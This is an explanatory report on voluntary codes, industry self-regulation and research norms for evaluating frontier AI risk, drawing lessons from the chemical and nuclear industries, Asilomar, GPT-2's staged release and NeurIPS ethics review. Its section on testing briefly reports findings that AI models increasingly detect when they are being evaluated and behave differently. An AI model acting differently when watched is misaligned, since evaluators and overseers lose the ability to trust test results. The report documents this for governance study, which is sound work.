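# Voluntary codes of conduct and community norms for evaluating AI risk

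## What voluntary codes are and how they evaluate risk

A code of conduct is a written set of rules that organisations or professionals agree to follow although no law requires them to. Advertisers, toy makers and telephone companies have had such codes for decades. Since 2023, companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have written them too. Their codes deal mostly with risk evaluation, which means finding what harm a system could cause, measuring how likely and severe that harm is, and judging whether it is acceptable. Most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways.

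The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. It also found little evidence of how well the practices work outside the laboratory, partly because companies report so few incidents.

### From private promise to licence

These arrangements range from private to public, depending on who writes the rules and who can punish a breach. The most private is a single company's promise about its own conduct, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It is this kind of promise unless a law gives it more force.

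A community norm is an expectation shared among researchers or developers. It involves more people than a voluntary code and is often less fully written down. Peers, journals, conferences and funders uphold it, for instance by refusing to publish instructions for making a weapon. Sometimes an organisation puts such norms in writing. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* cites the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM set up. The Partnership issues guidance on publishing research responsibly but has no authority to supervise anyone.

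Under self-regulation, firms write, apply and enforce their own rules without a public authority. The *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), between the European Parliament, Council and Commission, describes it as common guidelines that businesses and associations adopt "amongst themselves and for themselves". The OECD, a policy body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term more broadly in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) to include schemes that a government helps to draft or enforce.

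In these mixed schemes, called co-regulation, the law sets a duty and a code that industry helps to write supplies the detail. Governments usually do this by endorsing a code of practice in legislation, according to an earlier OECD review (2002). As a safeguard, the 2003 European agreement required the law to state what would happen if companies ignored the code or the arrangement failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI resembles these schemes, since signing is voluntary but a signatory can use the code to show that it meets a legal duty.

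Under legal risk management, the law itself requires risk to be assessed and reduced, and a regulator or court enforces that duty. Many such laws punish breaches after they happen, but licensing requires permission beforehand. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as examples of licensed activities. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for schemes in which the permission applies to a product. Under these schemes, a firm may not sell the product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

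Voluntary rules can become binding. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and by 2012 a federal agency had made it mandatory, according to the OECD.

Whether a problem suits direct regulation or self-regulation depends partly on the stakes. Australian government guidance, which the Australian Law Reform Commission summarises in *Factors in determining regulatory form*, favours direct regulation for high-risk problems and self-regulation where there is no major concern for public health or safety. By that test, a model that could help someone make a pathogen is a poor candidate for self-regulation. The need for speed, however, favours self-regulation, because major legislation takes years while the best models improve from month to month. Voluntary guidance can also describe a practice in more detail than a statute, though *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*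 (2026) points out that an organisation can ignore it without penalty.

These codes apply to the people who build AI models. They are separate from behaviour specifications, which AI companies write to define how a model should act in various situations and to guide its training and testing. A company could train a model to follow its specification exactly and still release it without ever testing whether it can write malware.

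### The six steps of risk evaluation

Codes for AI differ mainly in which steps of an evaluation they cover and who carries out those steps. The first step is to identify hazards. Companies do this with threat modelling, in which staff map out how a system might cause harm, and taxonomies, which are ready-made lists of risk types. A hazard missed at this stage won't be tested for later. In 1937 the American drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not the toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

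Testing checks whether a listed danger is real. A benchmark gives the model a fixed set of tasks, while in red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and that red teams with limited access or resources often miss faults. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

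The next two steps are setting a threshold and deciding what to do if a model reaches it. AI companies often combine them in an "if-then" commitment. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and monitor users more closely. Choosing the threshold means deciding how much risk other people will bear, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's choice before release.

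Companies usually disclose a model's test results and known limitations in a document called a system card. Finally, an independent evaluator runs new tests on the model or examines the developer's safety practices.

| Step | Who does it under a pure code | Who does it under a law |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the hazards | The company | The legislature or regulator names those the company must cover; the company may add more |
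| Testing for them | The company, or testers it invites | Usually still the company, to requirements the regulator sets |
| Setting a threshold | The company | The legislature or regulator, or the company subject to their review |
| Deciding what to do | The company | The company within legal limits; under licensing, the regulator decides on release |
| Disclosing the result | The company, as far as it chooses | The company, which must report what the law requires |
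| Having someone check | Nobody, unless the company invites an outside evaluator | A regulator, a court or an auditor the law requires |

The company does most of the testing whether the rules are voluntary or set by law. *Certified Safe* proposes a legal scheme for AI that borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The regulator would list the requirements for releasing a model, the developer would plan an experiment for each one, and the regulator would decide whether the results met the requirements. The main difference under law is that someone outside the company sets the threshold, makes the final decision and does the checking.

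AI companies evaluate their own compliance with their voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes companies that define what safety means, evaluate themselves against that definition and then interpret the results. An industry could do better by paying for accredited laboratories or independent auditors. *Beyond Training* (2026) places such bodies outside pure self-regulation and argues that some technical methods of proving compliance mean little unless a trusted third party vouches for them.

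### Why breaking a shared promise can pay

Suppose two rival companies have promised to test their models fully. Testing takes money and time, so a company that quietly skips it gains an advantage over a rival that keeps its promise. Each cell below lists company A's earnings first.

| | B tests fully | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A skips** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by testing and 5 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A earns 1 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 4 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

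If a company that skips testing is certain to lose an amount P, skipping brings 5 − P against a rival that tests and 2 − P against a rival that skips, while testing still brings 4 or 1. Testing is the better choice in both cases when P is greater than 1. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce the payoff from skipping, but skipping would remain the better choice. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a study of compliance in the drug industry, warns that AI firms may come to treat fines as an overhead if safety testing becomes too burdensome.

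Penalties are rarely certain. If breaches are detected with probability q, a company that cares about its average earnings expects to lose q × P by skipping the test, so it will test only if P is greater than 1/q. The penalty must exceed 2 if half of breaches are detected, and 10 if only one in ten is. A penalty of 10 is twice the most a company can earn by skipping the test in this game, and the company may not have that much to lose. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets cannot cover its liabilities. Beyond that point, a larger penalty adds no deterrence, but better detection still does.

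The example also shows free riding, in which a firm enjoys the reputation a shared code brings without bearing the cost of following it. A firm that never signs is beyond the reach of penalties that apply only to signatories. It also avoids the cost of compliance and, as the OECD notes, may still benefit if the code keeps formal regulation away.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a prize. Unsafe development is faster and cheaper, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe team's gains. If the unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast, private and common interests conflict, by the model's formulas, when the risk of disaster is roughly 33% to 78%. Below that range, unsafe development is better for the group, and above it, teams choose safety without intervention. A team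 can pledge to develop safely on condition that its rival also pledges, and a team that breaks its pledge is slowed down as punishment. These pledges produced socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario the researchers considered, whether the rival or an outside institution did the punishing. The result depends on someone detecting and punishing breaches.

The two-company table also leaves out that rivals meet more than once and that one disaster could ruin them both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms face a rising risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest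 alone can make them hold back. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a reason to value disclosure even where no regulator reads the reports.

There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simplified race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who fell behind were also more likely to choose unsafely. The researchers looked for these patterns after their pre-registered hypotheses, about the size of the risk and people's taste for it, had failed. The findings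 are suggestive, and individuals playing a game may behave differently from executives making decisions for a company.

### What stands in for a fine

When courts can't enforce a code, the penalty for breaking it is usually expected to be a loss of reputation. Firms join codes to look better to consumers and governments, and they lose that benefit if they publicly break them. But firms in the same industry partly share a reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers how an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, would affect every AI developer's reputation. The company that caused the accident would bear only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

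Peers can press a rule-breaker in private, write safety terms into contracts, or refuse to work with it. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market gives the others a motive to do the same. Customers can switch suppliers, and a large customer can make compliance a condition of purchase. Customers are more likely to do either over a fault that harms them than over a risk to other people.

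Insurers have stronger tools, since they can charge careless firms more, inspect them, or refuse to cover companies that ignore agreed practices. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also describes insurers that underpriced risk to win business or settled for superficial compliance checks. Trout doubts that an effective insurance market for catastrophic AI risks will form unless government requires cover.

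Employees matter mainly because they can see what outsiders cannot. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test can object, resign or report it, which makes detection more likely. Some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers because much AI development happens out of public view.

Fear of legislation can also push an industry to regulate itself. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", or unexpectedly large mobile phone bills. The industry's trade association revised its code to promise customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold, kept the right to revive it, and tracked each company's compliance on a public website. The arrangement had a legal backstop, which is a law or credible threat of law that takes effect if a voluntary code fails. British payday lenders adopted their own standards in 2012, but a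 government survey the following year found that they were not fully complying, and the OECD report describes this as a failure of self-regulation. In the model behind *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, waiting for such a failure makes it harder to correct, because an industry that has nearly abandoned compliance needs a somewhat larger incentive to return to it than it would have needed to stay compliant.

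## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical and nuclear power industries both began regulating themselves after a disaster, and both have done so for long enough to judge the results. Chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so economists could compare companies that joined the industry's safety programme with companies that did not. That comparison is impossible for nuclear power because every operator joined, so the evidence is mostly about how the inspections work and what happens to a plant that does badly.

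### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

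Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. A company had to set up the right procedures and staff, but it chose its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

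Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but at the time of the study it had never done so. One board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason no company had been expelled, since it restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

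Supporters expected informal pressure to be enough. They thought executives could embarrass laggards at industry meetings, and workshops could spread techniques that cut both pollution and costs. Sceptics thought the programme would attract the worst polluters, because membership would make a dirty company hard for outsiders to tell from a clean one and would let it argue in court after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

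King and Lenox tested these predictions with government data from 1987 to 1996 on 246 toxic chemicals from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies. There were 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of each size and type would normally emit in each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

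The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than comparable companies that did not. After 1990 they also improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year, which is a small gap given that yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference was clearer in total emissions, where non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points once the programme began and members' by only about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

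When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record in other years, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were in comparison with non-members. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had failed to help than that it had done harm.

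Companies also chose whether to join, which could bias the results. The programme would look worse than it was if companies struggling with pollution joined to get help, and better if those that joined already planned to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking at a company's other plants. Suppose local politics force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to join too, although New Jersey's politics have no direct effect on what the Louisiana plant emits. The researchers could use such differences to separate the effect of membership from what a plant would have emitted anyway. The method fails if cleaner techniques spread from one plant to the other, which they checked for with statistical tests.

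Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and several of its tests showed increases of 7–9%.

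Estimates of the programme's effect depend heavily on the comparison group. The earlier version also reported that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% among non-members. These raw figures may overstate the programme's effect, because members were concentrated in dirtier sectors, where federal rules on hazardous air pollutants may have forced large cuts anyway. Economists have had the same difficulty judging voluntary pollution programmes generally. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe one camp that considers them quite effective and another that considers them useless or even harmful.

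The results for accidents favour the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Oddly, the first method gave a larger fall for accidents linked to process safety or breaches of the codes (5.75 per 100 plants) than for all accidents. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is unclear.

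One plausible explanation for why the programme failed on pollution but helped with accidents is that managers already had good reason to prevent accidents. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, and the explosion makes the news, whereas its routine emissions are breathed by its neighbours.

The association overhauled Responsible Care in the early 2000s. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care.

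From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members' facilities and equivalent ones before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. The effect of certification is hard to separate from that of the rest of the overhaul because the changes came so close together. The data behind the unfavourable pollution results end in 2001 at the latest, so those results are not evidence against the certified version of the programme.

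### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences traces INPO's emphasis on self-assessment partly to the nuclear navy.

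After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the national commission on the disaster, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), looked at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit.

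An INPO inspection took five or six weeks. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching staff at work and in simulator exercises. It then wrote and reviewed its report. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to just tick boxes. The plant had to explain how it would fix each problem, and INPO shared useful lessons with the rest of the industry without naming the plant.

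INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, and only 10–15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. Other utilities might then lend staff to help. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

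The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to its members' own plants. It could read the grades but not copy them, and it charged better-graded sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equivalent level of oversight or risk losing its cover, and none had tried.

INPO did not publish its grades, but it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The clearest difference from Responsible Care in its early years is that a utility that ignored its peers faced an agency that could close its plant.

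In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first in-depth account of this system and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the executives' sense that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. Rees did not think that feeling was enough by itself, and later described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The United States has had no nuclear accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident.

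The nuclear industry also had a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about three-eighths of an inch of material to hold back the coolant. The NRC had let the plant run despite strong signs that it was breaking the rules, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture*. Critics such as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had long accused the NRC of giving way to the industry, as in its report *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* INPO's inspections had not prevented the problem either, and two layers of inspection offer less protection than they appear to if each relies on the other.

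### When promises lead to better compliance

Two industries are a small sample, and they differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, a larger group, to learn when facilities that had committed to police themselves went on to improve their compliance.

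Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. The two findings are consistent if a facility that signs under threat mainly wants to remove the threat, while one that signs freely intends to comply but still does better when watched. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This is a problem for any voluntary code because these facilities most need to change, and in chemicals the dirtier companies tended to join.

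Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their results also suggest a drawback to legal backstops, since companies that sign a code under threat of legislation may be less committed to carrying it out.

### How far the conditions hold for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can help manage the risks of frontier models. They chose two industries in which such bodies had been key to improving safety. The chemical industry would have been a less encouraging example, so it matters which of these industries AI resembles.

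AI looks more like nuclear power than chemicals in the number of companies involved. Only a few companies build frontier models, and all the major American ones except xAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, according to an article in Lawfare. Members of a small group can notice when one of them cheats. But regulation limited economic competition among nuclear utilities, and inspections by another utility's engineers gave away little of commercial value. AI companies compete directly, and an engineer inspecting a rival's laboratory would see the training methods that give the rival its lead. Peer inspection like INPO's would therefore be much harder to arrange. Independent evaluators could avoid part of that problem if companies trusted them with the same access.

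The small group may also grow. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers had not seen the benefits of membership and were more likely to regard it as red tape. INPO could count on every utility's support partly because they had all lived through Three Mile Island.

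A shared reputation does not always motivate companies to reduce the harm they cause. In the chemical industry, it brought companies into Responsible Care but did not make them pollute less. King and Lenox suggest that this is because a chemical company's pollution hurts its fellow members only if the public notices, whereas fishermen who overfish destroy their own catch. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities had more at stake because they could not operate without the government's permission, and an accident anywhere might have led the government to withdraw it from all of them. For AI companies, the strength of this motive depends on whether they expect one company's disaster to bring restrictions on the rest.

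AI differs most from both industries in how hard its harms are to measure. INPO could track safety-system performance and workers' total radiation exposure, which plants record continually and which can reveal a decline long before an accident. Chemical companies had to report their emissions by law. Even so, experts disagreed about how to compare the toxicity of different chemicals, and the correlation between the scale that King and Lenox used and a newer government scale was only 0.43. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Companies that build AI have no agreed unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon, so an AI code could fail as Responsible Care did without anyone being able to prove it.

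The accident results suggest that a code will work better for some AI risks than for others. Shared advice on preventing faults that drive customers away, such as an AI system deleting their files, has a good chance of helping. A slightly higher risk of a biological attack is more like routine pollution, where Responsible Care failed, because the harm falls mostly on other people.

Insurance might shift some of this cost back to developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes borrowing from nuclear law. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm up to a limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance for it. INPO's link to insurance had a narrower basis, since its members were insuring their own plants. An AI insurer would need something like INPO's grades to charge careful developers less.

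AI has no established regulator comparable to the NRC, which can send inspectors into a plant and shut it down. The article in Lawfare proposes that AI companies write and enforce binding rules under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The success of such a scheme depends on how closely the government supervises it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed", as the Deepwater Horizon commission recounts.

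The NRC plans fewer plant inspections, which may test how much self-regulation depends on the regulator. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than the agency's own. If Short and Toffel's findings apply to nuclear plants, that culture is strong partly because of the inspections.

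## Norms that researchers set for themselves

Scientists also write rules for themselves, sometimes before any accident has happened. These community norms cover which experiments to run and which results to publish.

### Asilomar and the funders' rules

The best-known example concerns recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the work after other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that joined DNA from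 animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and their summary statement described four levels. Minimal-risk work needed only the good practice of any microbiology laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers and rooms that kept air from flowing out. The statement also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and it ruled out a few experiments, including some with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. AI companies' safety frameworks apply the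 same principle when they require stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities.

The risk estimates were largely guesswork, because nobody had yet done the experiments to test them. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

The norm became enforceable the next year, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the conference's conclusions and made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost federal grants and resigned a chairmanship.

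The NIH guidelines did not cover companies that paid for their own research. Congress considered bills in the late 1970s to include these companies but passed none, though many chose to comply. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied to everyone within its borders, including companies. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

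Companies that build frontier models pay for their own research, so no public funder can discipline them by withdrawing a grant. They are in the same position as the firms that were outside the NIH's authority.

### GPT-2 and the decision to hold back a model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. AI researchers commonly published their models in full, but OpenAI at first released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, while watching for signs of misuse.

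*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports findings on GPT-2 from OpenAI and its university partners. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

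This does not settle whether the caution was needed. Nine months is a short time, and OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers. OpenAI also had little control over what others released. In August 2019, three months before it released the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University published a version of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They had broken no rule they had agreed to, and OpenAI had no means of punishing them. The delay did give researchers some time to study the model and build detectors.

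Release practice has changed a great deal since 2019. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own machines and let customers use it over the internet, so it could watch for misuse and cut people off. Companies can now also restrict one ability while releasing the rest. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI was responding to an ability it had identified in Astra, whereas with GPT-2 in 2019 it was guessing what people might do with the model.

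Restricted release also raises the question of who may share what testers learn. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos model to search for security flaws, and at first they had to keep their findings within the programme. The partners had asked for this confidentiality, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026).

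A company that restricts access to a model can close the account of a customer who misuses it, but the norm gives outsiders no way to punish a company that releases a model too early. The norm also does not constrain developers who publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

A conference can apply one rule to thousands of researchers, because their careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and possible effects on society.

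Authors responded unevenly. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements and found that they varied in specificity and in how much uncertainty they expressed. Common subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer expert guidance. An author who has proved a theorem about optimisation may have little to say about society, and those whose work is dangerous have a reason to leave out anything that might get the paper rejected.

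The conference also introduced an ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and ethics specialists then examined it if it had done well on technical grounds. The specialists examined only 13 of roughly 9,500 submissions in 2020. The organisers rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. These numbers don't measure how much risky work authors submitted, because the specialists did not see papers that failed on technical grounds.

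In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Under the 2025 rules, the organisers reject any paper submitted without it. Authors use the checklist to state whether they discuss possible harms and whether they describe safeguards for any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. They may answer "no" if they explain why. Reviewers can still send a paper to ethics specialists, who advise the people deciding whether to accept it.

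A checklist is quicker to fill in than an essay, but authors can also fill it in without much thought. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered NeurIPS authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Authors volunteered 234 papers, and 70% of those who answered a survey said they would revise the paper or the checklist as a result. The researchers also found that made-up justifications could earn better marks from the assistant. The volunteers were probably more conscientious than most authors, so incomplete answers may be more common across the conference as a whole.

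Rejection is a penalty for a doctoral student who needs publications, but it comes after the research is done, and the paper may already be online. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, set their precautions before the experiment began. A company can avoid this review completely by not submitting its work to a conference, and much of the research behind the strongest commercial models is never submitted.

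### Pledges and missing data in biology

In biology, a community norm can apply to a physical step. A scientist who has designed a protein with AI usually needs to order DNA to make it, and the supplier can refuse the order.

The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety in October 2023 and promised to help write voluntary guidelines for the field, according to UW Medicine's *AI safety summit on protein design* (2023). The resulting statement appeared in March 2024. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed when UW Medicine published *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and they promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm". Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reports 154 signatories by mid-March, and the Institute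 for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports more than 170 later that year. Signatories also agreed to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standard for screening each order for dangerous sequences.

A signatory who breaks the pledge risks colleagues' disapproval but not a fine. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which built the protein-folding system AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories, GeekWire reported, and the company pointed to its own AI principles instead. The pledge also does not stop someone who wants to make a weapon, since that person has no reason to sign and can look for a supplier that does not screen orders. A rule for suppliers would do more. In 2024 the US government issued a framework that would have made using suppliers that screen a condition of federal research money, much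 as the NIH had attached conditions to its funding after Asilomar. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that some screening software missed. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and left the sensitive details with an organisation that decides who may see them. In *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, experts who met in January 2025 recommended screening that can handle AI-designed sequences.

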